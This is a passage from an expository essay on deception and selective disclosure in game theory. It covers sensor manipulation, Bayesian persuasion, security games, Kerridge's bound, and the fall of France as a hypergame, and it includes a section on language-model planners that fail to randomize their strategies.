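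Even when nobody can manipulate it, the sensor lowers the attacker's cost only slightly, because both sites hold at least one unit and a sensor that detects nearly every unit usually reports both as defended. With p = q = 0.9, the cost rises again to 0.582. The best sensor of this type detects half of all units and lowers the cost only to 0.55.

### When a sensor is reliable

Hespanha and colleagues call a sensor reliable if it is at least as likely to detect two hidden units as one shown unit. Under their formula, this means that

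2q − q² ≥ p.

When the condition holds, the defender can't raise the detection rate at the weaker site above the rate at the stronger one, even by showing the lone unit every time. A detection is therefore still evidence that the site is the stronger one, and the attacker should be naive. When the condition fails, showing the unit every time would make the weaker site's detection rate the higher of the two, so some intermediate frequency of showing it makes the rates equal.

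The condition is demanding. A sensor that detects 90 percent of shown units must also detect at least 68 percent of hidden ones. Of all the combinations in which shown units are easier to detect than hidden ones, two-thirds fail the test. Hespanha and colleagues expected such sensors to be common in practice. Hespanha later called the same property "trustworthy" in *Application and Value of Deception*, which may be the better name, since a sensor can report exactly what is in front of it and still fail the test.

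A target with several sensors can tolerate the loss of some of them. In *Sensor Manipulation Games in Cyber Security*, Hespanha studies a security system that must make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to lock out a user. It has N equally accurate sensors. An intruder may have taken over M of them, and the system cannot identify which. If each sensor errs with a small probability e, the system's chance of a wrong decision in equilibrium shrinks roughly as e to the power (N + 1 − 2M)/2. Each compromised sensor therefore has the same effect as losing two sound ones, so nine sensors of which two are compromised are about as good as five sound ones. Even perfect sensors help only if the intruder controls fewer than half of them.

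The system should usually follow the majority. But if it is nearly certain that the intruder is manipulating the compromised sensors, it should sometimes decide against a unanimous report. An intruder who always falsified these sensors' reports would make them disagree with any accurate sensor, so unanimity would mean that all the uncompromised sensors had erred. With three sensors, one of them compromised, and an error rate of 10 percent, this exception applies only if the system assigns manipulation a probability above 98 percent.

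### The limit on what deception can do

In the first version of the game, the attacker had no information and lost 0.6. It never lost more than that in the later versions, however much control the defender had over the sensor. In the port game too, the attacker never lost more than it would have with no information, and this holds for every zero-sum game with finitely many actions that both sides know.

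Let V be the target's expected loss in equilibrium when it has no evidence. In a zero-sum game, the target's equilibrium strategy keeps its expected loss at or below V whatever action the deceiver takes. In the sensor game, this strategy is the coin toss. Now suppose the target receives evidence that the deceiver may forge, hide or select, but the losses still depend only on the two sides' actions. The target can ignore the evidence and use its old strategy, which still keeps its expected loss at or below V because the deceiver has no new actions that affect the losses. The target's equilibrium strategy in the new game guarantees the lowest expected loss it can secure, so its expected loss in that game can't exceed V either.

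Deception can therefore lower the target's result to V, but no further, by making the evidence worthless. The deceiver achieves this if it can make the evidence independent of its real action while still playing its equilibrium strategy from the game without evidence. It can do so by showing the lone unit 11 percent of the time.

The floor is a special case of the more general result that extra information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) prove this in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, extending a theorem by Marcin Pęski from finite games to a broad class of games with continuous measurements and actions.

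### Why total control makes deception useless

Hespanha and colleagues found that deception helps a defender who can partly manipulate the attacker's sensor but is useless to one who controls the sensor completely, because an intelligent attacker then ignores whatever the defender shows it. They describe this result as a paradox.

The paradox disappears when deception is compared with what the defender could get without it. A defender with total control can show nothing, in which case the attacker loses 0.6, and deception can't improve on that. If the sensor sometimes detects hidden units, deception can make up for some of the defender's disadvantage. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the attacker loses 0.582 if the defender only hides its units and 0.6 if it also deceives in the right proportion, so deception is worth 0.018 per game. It is worth most, 0.05, when the sensor detects half of all hidden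 units and at least three-quarters of shown ones.

These amounts are also the most the defender should give up to manipulate the sensor. The model has no penalty for showing a unit, but a real battery may lose something by revealing its position.

### When deception needs the wrong deployment

To deceive the attacker in this game, the defender must place a unit at the weaker site, because it has nothing else to show there. This does not hurt the defender when c1 = 0.4 and c2 = 0.8, because it wants to split its units anyway. That changes when c1 + c2 is less than 1, because one or two units then offer little protection.

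With c1 = 0.2 and c2 = 0.6, and p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 as before, the defender now gets 0.5 against a blind attacker if it keeps all three units together and only 0.4 if it splits them. It therefore gives up a fifth of its protection whenever it splits them to deceive. In equilibrium, the defender hides all three units at one site about 51 percent of the time and otherwise splits them and shows the lone one. The attacker is naive 36 percent of the time and blind the rest. It loses 0.451, compared with 0.5 if it had no sensor.

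The sensor is therefore unreliable but still useful to the attacker here. The 2000 paper describes it as effectively useless in this case too, which doesn't fit the paper's own formula for the cost. *Application and Value of Deception* later explains more clearly that the defender limits deception because of the cost of deceiving, and so leaves some information in the observations.

The published solution also has a limit that neither version mentions. If one or two units are nearly worthless, say c1 = 0.1 and c2 = 0.2, the formula for the attacker's probability of being naive gives about 2, which is impossible. The defender then gives up deception and hides all three units at one site. The attacker avoids any site where it detects something, and its loss is 0.36.

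### What the limit assumes

**Common knowledge.** A blind attacker needs to know only which sites it can strike and what it would lose at each. It doesn't need to know p, q or how often the defender shows its lone unit. But an optimizing planner that misjudges its evidence can still fall below the floor, as it did with the reversed radio signal in the port game. Suppose the attacker thinks the defender always hides its units, but the defender always shows the lone one. The attacker avoids detected units, as it should given its beliefs, and loses 0.742, compared with 0.6 for a coin toss.

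By trusting the sensor, this attacker saves 0.018 if it is right about the defender and loses 0.142 if it is wrong, so it should be almost 90 percent sure about the defender before trusting the sensor.

Deceivers can be wrong about the sensor as well. Kuhle quotes the tennis player Andre Agassi, who worked out that Boris Becker's tongue pointed to where he was about to serve. Becker didn't know he was sending this signal until later, so he could hardly have randomized it.

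The floor also gives no protection against an action that the target has never considered, as the fall of France illustrates.

If the two sides' interests are not completely opposed, true information that both sides understand can still do harm. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example by Bassan and colleagues in which two players guess the color of a card, one after the other, and the second hears the first player's guess. If they guess the same color, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the other color and each wins $3 on average, but when both have seen it, both name the true color and each wins only $2.

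Ignoring the card doesn't help the first player, because the second player has also seen it and will name the true color. A first player who guesses at random therefore wins only $1 on average. In games like this, a player can still guarantee itself some minimum by ignoring what it knows, but that minimum may be lower than what it would have won if nobody had known anything.

A deceiver can also achieve more when its interests partly overlap with its adversary's. Sayin and Başar (2019), in *Persuasion-based Robust Sensor Design Against Attackers with Unknown Control Objectives*, consider an intruder who taps a control system's sensors and sends the system commands of its own. If the intruder wanted only to hurt the system, the defender should reveal nothing useful through the sensors. But an intruder whose aim partly overlaps with the system's may do less harm with some information than with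 none. The defender can then encode the sensor readings to steer the intruder toward less harmful commands, even if the intruder knows the code.

An attacker can safely ignore the evidence only if the defender can't predict what it will do instead, for example because it randomizes. Pan and colleagues show this in a game with a real asset and a decoy, which they solved on a four-by-four grid. The attacker initially believes there is an 80 percent chance that a particular site is the real asset. The defender scores −20.6 on average if the attacker knows the truth and −16.68 in equilibrium, an improvement of 19 percent. Against the equilibrium defender, an attacker that ignores the evidence and walks straight to the likelier site does just as well as one that plays optimally. But if the defender knows the attacker will do this, it can stop wasting resources on the decoy and raise its score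 to −16.

In the three-unit game, the penalty for being predictable is larger. If the defender knows that a blind attacker always strikes A, it puts all three units there, and the attacker loses 1 instead of 0.6.

Planners built on language models are prone to this error. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a version of matching pennies. In the symmetric version, where the right strategy is to choose between the two actions at random with equal probability, models that reasoned before answering nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies in one of the two roles. Foster also raised the prize for one action. This shouldn't have changed the player's own mixture, but at the highest prize the models chose that action at least 95 percent of the time. Human subjects in an earlier experiment did much the same. In many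 replies, the models worked out the correct probabilities and then picked a single action anyway. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had already found this gap between working out a mixed strategy and carrying it out.

A random number generator solves only part of the problem. When Foster gave the models a generator and told them which probabilities to use, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. When they had to choose the probabilities themselves, some stopped using the generator as the stakes changed. Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98 percent of decisions in the symmetric game, but in only 7 percent when one prize was larger. An opponent who knew the models' habits could still win about 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Foster found no reliable gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

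Other evidence looks more favorable. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new card games with betting and hidden information, and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches. In 27 games for which it computed exact equilibria, the leading models achieved the equilibrium value. That is impressive in unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show that the models are safe from exploitation. Pan's blind attacker also achieved the equilibrium value until its opponent adapted. The models in the tournament played single deals against unidentified opponents, with no memory of earlier deals, so opponents couldn't learn their habits. Gemini 3.8 Flash finished among the top four in the tournament and was also one of the four models that Foster found exploitable.

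The practical remedy for a planner facing the three-unit defender is to choose between A and B using a random source outside the model. Someone must first work out the right odds, which are even here only because the two sites are equally valuable.

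## Selective disclosure to a Bayesian opponent

In a zero-sum game, the most harm a deceiver can do to a rational target is to make its evidence worthless. Many conflicts are not zero-sum. For example, a guard and an intruder may both prefer no attack to an attack that ends in a fight. In such cases, a deceiver can gain by disclosing evidence selectively, even when the target knows exactly how the deceiver selects it. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The sender announces in advance a rule for what evidence a Bayesian receiver will see, chosen to influence the receiver's action. Because the sender follows this rule, the practice is deceptive only by comparison with full disclosure.

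### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers both kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the full result.

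With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with probability one-half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. (The model assumes that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. He could break the tie by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people.)

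| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants although she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. She is still right to convict. She makes 30 errors per 100 cases with or without the prosecutor's evidence, but with it she convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

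### The average posterior and the ceiling it sets

The prosecutor can't win every case because of a constraint on the judge's beliefs. Let G stand for guilt and s for a result of the investigation. The probability of seeing s, multiplied by the probability of guilt after seeing it, is the probability that both occur:

P(s) × P(G | s) = P(G and s).

Adding this up over all possible results gives P(G), the prior. The average posterior, weighted by how often each result occurs, therefore equals the prior. In the example, the judge's belief is 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the other 40 percent, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian reasoning imposes no other constraint. Any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some disclosure rule.

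A ceiling on persuasion follows directly. Suppose the receiver does what the sender wants whenever its posterior reaches a threshold t, and that this happens in a fraction q of cases. Those cases alone contribute at least q × t to the average posterior, and the remaining cases can't contribute less than zero. So q × t can't exceed the prior, and

q ≤ prior / t.

For the prosecutor, this gives a maximum of 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent, which he achieves. If the judge required 90 percent certainty, she would convict at most a third of defendants. The same arithmetic applies to a military planner who knows the enemy's disclosure rule. Suppose the planner thinks a landing at some port is 20 percent likely and would move the reserve there only if that probability rose to at least 60 percent. The enemy can then use selective disclosure to get the reserve moved at most one time in three.

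To maximize the probability of conviction, the sender must leave the judge with a belief exactly at the threshold when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits. Stronger evidence in a conviction, or any suspicion remaining after an acquittal, would use up probability of guilt that could have produced more convictions.

The general method for finding the best disclosure rule uses a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is flat at 0 up to a belief of 0.5, where it jumps to 1. A disclosure rule that splits the prior into two posteriors gives the sender an average payoff equal to the height, at the prior, of the straight line between the two corresponding points. The most the sender can get is therefore the height, at the prior, of the graph's concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve on or above the graph. The prosecutor's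 envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. The sender should reveal nothing if the graph is concave and everything if it is convex.

With many possible states of the world, nobody can draw this graph, and the calculation can become very hard. In *On the Hardness of Signaling*, Dughmi (2018) considers a third party who knows the facts of a zero-sum game and informs both players publicly. If a standard conjecture about finding hidden clusters in random graphs is true, no efficient algorithm can find the disclosure rule that most favors one of the players, even though the game itself is easy to solve.

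### Warnings from a patrol

The same method works for a defender who wants to deter attacks. Suppose a patrol guards one of three identical sites, chosen at random each night. An attacker travels to one of them and then decides whether to strike. It gains 1 if the site is unguarded, loses 1 if the patrol is there, and gets 0 if it goes home. Its expected payoff from striking is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so it always strikes.

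Now the defender puts up a warning at a site whenever the patrol is there, and half the time when it isn't. The attacker knows this rule. Over six typical nights at one site:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol present | 2 nights | 0 nights |
| Patrol absent | 2 nights | 2 nights |

After a warning, the patrol is present with probability one-half, so striking would gain the attacker nothing on average. Ties are settled in the sender's favor, as with the judge, so the attacker does not strike. Without a warning, the attacker knows that the site is unguarded and strikes. Attacks fall from every night to one night in three, although the attacker knows that half of the warnings are bluffs. The attacker's expected payoff is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, the same as before.

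Whether the defender gains depends on how much it values each outcome. The table shows its average payoff per night for three sets of values.

| Defender's payoff from an attack | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| −2 if unguarded, +1 if guarded | −1 | −0.67 |
| −1 if unguarded, 0 if guarded | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| −1 if unguarded, +1 if guarded (zero-sum) | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The warnings prevent attacks that would have succeeded half the time and gained the attacker nothing on average. Under the first set of values, the defender would have lost an average of 0.5 on each of these attacks, so it benefits from preventing them. In the zero-sum version, the defender's loss equals the attacker's gain, so preventing these attacks has no benefit.

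Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues prove the general result in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*. If the attacker would strike without disclosure, the defender gains from disclosure only when an attack would have negative value for the defender at the belief where the attacker is indifferent between striking and not striking. They also prove that the best disclosure rule gives the attacker the same expected payoff as no disclosure.

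If the attacker would otherwise stay away and the value is positive, the defender gains by luring it in. Suppose the defender gains 2 from catching an attacker, loses 1 if an unguarded site is hit, and guards the site 60 percent of the time. The attacker's payoffs are as before, so without disclosure it stays away and both sides get 0. Now suppose the defender truthfully announces the patrol's presence, but only on a third of the guarded nights. Out of 100 nights, 20 have announcements and 80 are silent. Half of the silent nights are guarded, so the attacker is willing to strike on them. The defender gains 2 on 40 nights and loses 1 on another 40, an average of 0.4 per night over all 100. Xu and colleagues suggest that this case fits fake targets, which the defender hardly minds losing.

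Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, prove that a sender who shares the receiver's payoffs should reveal everything, and that a sender in a zero-sum game does best to reveal nothing. For many payoffs in between, the sender does best to mix truth and falsehood by sending the same message in different situations with chosen probabilities, a strategy they call misinformation.

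Suppose the weather forces a convoy to take route A 60 percent of the time and route B 40 percent. A planner wants to guard the right route and considers both errors equally bad. The convoy's side gains 3 if the planner wrongly guards B, but only 1 if it wrongly guards A. With no information, the planner guards A and is wrong 40 percent of the time, which gives the convoy's side 0.4 on average. The convoy's side can instead announce "B" whenever the convoy takes B and two-thirds of the time when it takes A. An announcement of "B" is right half the time, which is just enough for the planner to guard B. The planner is still wrong 40 percent of the time, but the convoy's side now gains 1.2 on average.

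### Air marshals, poachers and the order of events

Xu and colleagues illustrate their result with air marshals. Suppose 9 marshals protect 20 equally valuable flights, so that each flight has a 45 percent chance of carrying one. A hijacker gains 1 by attacking an unprotected flight and loses 1 by attacking a protected one, so it gains 0.1 on average and always attacks. The defender loses 2 when an unprotected flight is attacked and gains 1 when a protected one is, for an average loss of 0.65. If the captain announces a marshal on every protected flight and on nine-elevenths of the unprotected ones, the hijacker attacks only 10 percent of the time and the defender's average loss falls to 0.2. Disclosure achieves so much here because the hijacker was already close to being deterred, and one more marshal would have been enough without any announcements.

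Disclosure also changes the value of protection. The defender who gains 2 from a capture and loses 1 from a successful attack does worse without announcements when it raises coverage from 40 to 60 percent. Its payoff falls from 0.2 to 0 because the attacker no longer attacks. Xu and colleagues prove that under the best disclosure rule, more coverage of a target never hurts the defender. With that rule, the same increase in coverage raises this defender's payoff from 0.2 to 0.4.

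In these examples, the attacker chooses its target before it receives the message. The patrol's warnings would backfire if the attacker could look at all three sites before choosing. Suppose the defender posts one genuine warning and one bluff each night. The attacker would go to the site without a warning, which is always unguarded, and would win 1 every night instead of an average of 1/3.

*Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies attackers who hear the defender's message before choosing a target. Disclosure can't help a defender whose only secret is where its forces are. Each message would leave the attacker with a set of probabilities over the possible deployments, and the defender could instead randomize its deployment using whichever set serves it best, without sending any message.

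Disclosure can still help if the defender has some other secret. In one example, a poacher hunts two rhinos that are both in the lowlands 55 percent of the time and both in the mountains 45 percent. Each area has two pastures, and the rhinos always graze on separate ones. A ranger, who knows where they are from their radio tags, guards one of the two rhinos at random. The poacher gains 2 from hunting an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if caught hunting a guarded one, loses 0.5 on an empty pasture, and gets 0 by staying home. A lowland hunt gains the poacher 0.05 on average, so the poacher goes. The ranger loses 10 if a rhino dies, an average of 2.75 per day.

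The ranger can do better by giving public interviews. Out of 100 days, she gives a vague statement on all 45 mountain days and 45 of the lowland days. On the other 10 lowland days, she reveals that the rhinos are in the lowlands. After a vague statement, the two areas are equally likely, so the poacher expects to gain nothing from a hunt and stays home. He hunts only on the 10 days when she reveals the location, and her average loss falls to 0.5. Rabinovich and colleagues call their scheme "openly manipulative". The poacher knows that the ranger chose her words to exploit him, but he would do no better by ignoring them.

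They also simulated about 2,500 random security games with 15 targets each. The defender's gain from disclosure grew with the number of possible secrets and shrank as the two sides' payoffs became more opposed, which agrees with the theory. They report gains of more than 40 percent in at least half of the games. The percentage is hard to interpret, and less informative than the trend, because it depends on where the payoff scale starts, and they had shifted all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

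All of this assumes that the defender controls what the attacker learns. *Security Games with Information Leakage*, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, treats the case where the attacker learns part of the day's deployment against the defender's wishes.

### Where an enemy's commitment could come from

A sender benefits from its disclosure rule only if the receiver believes the sender will follow it, and the sender usually has a reason to break it. If the attacker trusted the patrol warnings, a defender with payoffs of −2 and +1 could post one every night. The attacker would never strike, and the defender would get 0 instead of −0.67. An attacker who expects this will ignore the warnings and strike every time.

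*Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little 2023) gives a simple proof that this problem is general. If a sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, and its messages are cheap talk that nobody can check, it would always send whichever message worked best, so that message would carry no information. Persuasion therefore needs something more, and Little lists five possibilities: messages that are easier to send for senders with favorable information, shared interests, evidence that the receiver can verify, a reputation that the sender wants to keep, and commitment.

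Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption with examples from institutions. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. Major medical journals publish a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. In a public taste test, the audience can see both the test and the result. Little, however, finds commitment models poorly suited to explaining most of what researchers observe in political campaigns, partisan media and lobbying, although they have quickly become more popular among theorists.

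No court can enforce a disclosure rule between enemies. Hespanha objects to Stackelberg models because a leader would advertise a false policy, and that objection applies fully to a single decisive encounter. When encounters repeat, the target has some ways to check whether the defender follows its announced rule. Under the patrol's rule, ten warnings in a row at one site would occur less than 2 percent of the time, so an attacker who watches the site would soon suspect a defender that always warns.

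The defender could cheat in a way that is harder to spot by watching, by putting up warnings only when the patrol is absent. Warnings would still appear on two nights in three, but an attacker who struck on a night without one would always meet the patrol. The first capture would expose the cheat to anyone who heard about it, because the announced rule puts a warning at every guarded site. However, an attacker who always obeys the warnings learns nothing about whether they are true. Rabinovich and colleagues deal with this problem by having their ranger log her activities in public records that anyone can verify afterward.

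Verifiable evidence can replace commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) let a sender run tests in private and show only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender ran, but the sender can't forge results. Under fairly general conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as with full commitment. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have a response bad enough for the sender to deter it from deviating. The second condition holds if the sender always wants the same action.

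In one example, a seller has a product that is good with probability one-half. A buyer will adopt it only if they think it is at least 75 percent likely to be good, so the probability of adoption is at most 0.5 / 0.75, or two-thirds. The seller can run one test half the time, two tests a quarter of the time, and so on, halving the probability with each extra test.

If the seller could run only one test, it would choose one that all good products and a third of bad products pass. If the seller could secretly repeat that test, a bad product would pass at least once half the time. A displayed pass would then leave the buyer only 67 percent sure that the product is good, and the buyer would refuse. The seller therefore uses a harder test, which only a fifth of bad products pass. A pass on a single run would imply an 83 percent chance that the product is good. The buyer suspects hidden failures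 and lowers this to exactly 75 percent, which is enough for a sale, so the seller again reaches the two-thirds ceiling.

For a deceiver in a military conflict, the hardest condition to meet is that the evidence can't be forged. A missile test that foreign sensors can track comes close to meeting it, but a radio message doesn't because it is very easy to fake.

Results for other substitutes for commitment are mixed. Arieli and Stewart cite work in which a sender with a reputation to protect gets approximately the full benefit of commitment under some conditions. In other models, the sender usually gets less, for example when it can sometimes change the message or can choose its test after learning the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no form of communication can give the sender more than the full-commitment payoff. The ceiling of prior divided by threshold therefore also holds for a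 deceiver that can't commit, provided the target understands its strategy.

### Opponents who don't respond as expected

The best disclosure rule puts the receiver exactly at its threshold for acting, so the sender needs to know where that threshold is. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, show that a small error can make such a rule fail. In their example, a third of a seller's apples are good, and a buyer gains 1 from each good apple and loses 1 from each bad one. The seller labels every good apple and 49.9 percent of bad ones "probably good," and the buyer takes all the labeled apples, about two-thirds of the total. But the buyer takes none if it believes that only 32 percent of apples are good, if it values a good one at 0.98, or if a faulty random device applies the label to 50.1 percent of bad apples.

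In this example, the seller can protect itself against a more pessimistic buyer while giving up few sales. If it labels only 42 percent of bad apples "probably good," it sells about 61 percent of its stock, and the buyer will buy even if it thinks that just 30 percent of apples are good. Such protection is harder in more complicated problems. Yang and Zhang study receivers that may choose any action close enough to the best one. Even with two actions and three possible states, a sender that only recommends an action can get half or less of what it could with a more complex set of messages. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds the exact best rule in general.

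Quantal response is another way to model imperfect receivers. The receiver is more likely to choose better actions but still makes mistakes, and when it is exactly indifferent between two actions, it chooses each half the time. This is a problem for the patrol, whose warnings leave the attacker indifferent. Suppose the attacker is almost perfectly rational, so that it makes mistakes only when its options are nearly equal. It now strikes on half of the nights with a warning and on all of the others, or two nights in three overall. The defender gets −0.83, losing half the benefit of its warnings. It can recover most of this loss by bluffing slightly less often, which makes each warning more credible.

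*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) analyzes such receivers when they have two actions. If the sender cares only about which action the receiver takes, as the prosecutor does, the best rule reveals less to a more rational receiver. A sender that doesn't know how rational the receiver is can use a rule designed for a perfectly rational one and still get at least half of the best possible payoff. This guarantee requires a rule that fully reveals each unfavorable state instead of lumping them together. If the sender's payoff also depends on the true state, as the patrol's does, no rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff at every level of rationality.

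The opponent may also have private information. *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (Li and Zhu, 2022) describes a leading firm that wants to keep a start-up out of its market. The start-up makes product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45, and only the start-up knows which. Without signals, the leader can drive it out 55 percent of the time. If the start-up honestly reports its product, the leader can tailor its signals to that product and raise this to 86.25 percent.

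But a start-up that makes product 2 does better by claiming to make product 1, because the signals meant for the other type reveal when it can safely enter. The leader then succeeds only 52.5 percent of the time, which is worse than without signals. Li and Zhu show that a leader can still gain from signaling if it designs the signals with such lies in mind, but a deceiver that merely assumes it knows its target's payoffs is not protected against them.

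### How often evidence turns a Bayesian against the truth

The ceiling on persuasion, which limits how often a sender gets the action it wants, is related to a bound on how often a Bayesian's evidence points strongly away from the truth. D. Kerridge published this bound in 1963, and *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) gives a short proof that allows for unequal priors.

Let T be the true hypothesis, F all the false ones together, and D the evidence that the Bayesian sees. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, is

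P(F | D) / P(T | D) = [P(D | F) / P(D | T)] × [P(F) / P(T)].

Suppose D leaves the posterior on the truth at p or below. The left side is then at least (1 − p) / p. Rearranging gives

P(D | T) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × [P(F) / P(T)] × P(D | F).

Now add this up over every possible D that leaves the posterior so low. The left side becomes the probability that such evidence appears when T is true. On the right, the terms P(D | F) add up to at most 1, because they are probabilities of different outcomes under the same hypothesis. The chance that the posterior on the truth falls to p or below is therefore at most

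[p / (1 − p)] × [prior odds against the truth].

| Prior on the truth | Greatest chance that the posterior falls to 5% or below | Greatest chance that it falls to 1% or below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | No limit | No limit |

If a planner starts with even odds and knows the opponent's rule, the opponent can make it 95 percent sure of a falsehood at most about one time in 19. If the planner's prior on the truth is 0.001, the formula gives 53, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. This planner's belief in the truth started far below 5 percent, and the bound limits only how often that belief falls below the prior. Here it guarantees only that the posterior will rarely fall below about 0.00005. A deceiver therefore has the most room when the target already thinks the truth is unlikely.

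The bound is tight. For three-sevenths of innocent defendants, the prosecutor lowers the judge's belief in their innocence from 70 to 50 percent, and this share is the maximum that the formula allows. The patrol also reaches the maximum by bluffing at half of the unguarded sites.

A deceiver can't beat the bound by supplying evidence until the target is convinced and then stopping, because the proof holds for every stopping rule. Fowlie contrasts this with significance tests, where a researcher who keeps collecting data will eventually get as small a p-value as he likes.

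Francetich and Kreps (2014) show in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that, whatever the truth is, the expected posterior on it is never lower than the prior. This holds even for the prosecutor's evidence. When the defendant is guilty, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 30 to 50 percent, and when the defendant is innocent, her belief in innocence rises on average from 70 to about 79 percent.

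### When the truth is missing from the model

These guarantees hold only if the target has the right probabilities for the evidence under each hypothesis. If the patrol announces one rule and follows another, Kerridge's bound no longer applies to the attacker's posterior. An attacker who trusts the warnings can then do worse than one who ignores them, as with the reversed radio signal in the port game.

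They also don't help a target that has assigned the truth a prior of zero or has never considered it. The prior odds against the truth are then infinite, so the bound imposes no limit. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence.

More evidence doesn't necessarily reveal the mistake. People often cite Joseph Doob's 1953 theorem as a reason to trust Bayesian learning. It implies that, as data accumulate, a Bayesian becomes certain of the truth about a hypothesis, except on a set of data sequences to which its own prior gives probability zero. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) examines these exceptions. On some of them, the Bayesian becomes certain of a falsehood and can't tell this certainty from the justified kind.

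One example is an observer of coin tosses who assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter. The observer must therefore be certain that the proportion of heads will converge in the long run. An opponent who controls the results could produce alternating runs of heads and tails, each twice as long as the one before. The proportion would then oscillate forever, while the observer remained certain that it would converge. By Doob's theorem, such sequences have probability zero under the observer's prior, but an opponent who chooses the sequence need not follow that prior.

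A wrong model can also cause more ordinary lasting errors. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) constructs problems in which a program learns from examples to sort cases into two classes. The program considers many sorting rules, including the best one, but wrongly assumes that any given rule is equally likely to err on every case.

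In one such problem, the best rule is wrong 20 percent of the time. A full Bayesian learner, which averages over all the rules weighted by posterior probability, can end up with an error rate of nearly 26 percent, and a common shortcut that uses only the most probable rule can end up at about 36 percent. These error rates persist however many examples are available. Grünwald and Langford also proved a loose upper limit on the Bayesian's long-run average error, which is 72 percent when the best rule errs 20 percent of the time. A different method, which chooses a rule by its observed errors and a penalty for complexity, approaches the best rule's error rate in these problems. The Bayesian learner could do so if someone corrected its assumption about errors, but Bayes' rule can't make that correction because it only redistributes probability among the possibilities already in the model.

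## The fall of France as a hypergame

In May 1940, Germany broke through the French front in the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills where the French command thought a major attack was infeasible. By then, much of the French army had advanced into Belgium to stop an attack there. The French plan made sense given what the command believed, and a better calculation from the same beliefs would not have changed it. Such cases can be modeled as hypergames, in which the players hold different pictures of the game. Peter Bennett coined the term in 1977, and the fall of France became a classic example.

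### The game France saw and the game Germany saw

Bennett and Malcolm Dando published their model of the campaign in 1979, and Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel analyzed it again in 1984. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003), a thesis about a program that solves hypergames, sets out Fraser and Hipel's version in full. That version ranks the outcomes for each side instead of giving them numerical payoffs.

France could use its mobile forces to defend the Maginot Line (the chain of fortresses along the German border) or move them north into Belgium. In the game as France saw it, Germany could attack only at these two places. The ranks run from 1st (best) to 4th (worst).

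| French picture | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north |
|---|---|---|
| France defends the line | France 1st, Germany 4th | France 4th, Germany 1st |
| France moves north | France 3rd, Germany 3rd | France 2nd, Germany 2nd |

Here Germany does better by attacking in the north whatever France does. France should therefore expect an attack there, and its best response is to move its troops north, which gives it its second-best outcome instead of its fourth. Neither side could gain by changing its move alone, so this is an equilibrium. France also planned to bring its troops back south to hold the Maginot Line if the Germans attacked there after all. Bennett and Dando concluded that the plan had no fault in game-theoretic terms, since it covered every possibility that France saw.

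Germany saw a third option, so its picture had six outcomes.

| German picture | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north | Germany attacks through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France defends the line | France 1st, Germany 6th | France 6th, Germany 2nd | France 4th, Germany 3rd |
| France moves north | France 2nd, Germany 5th | France 3rd, Germany 4th | France 5th, Germany 1st |

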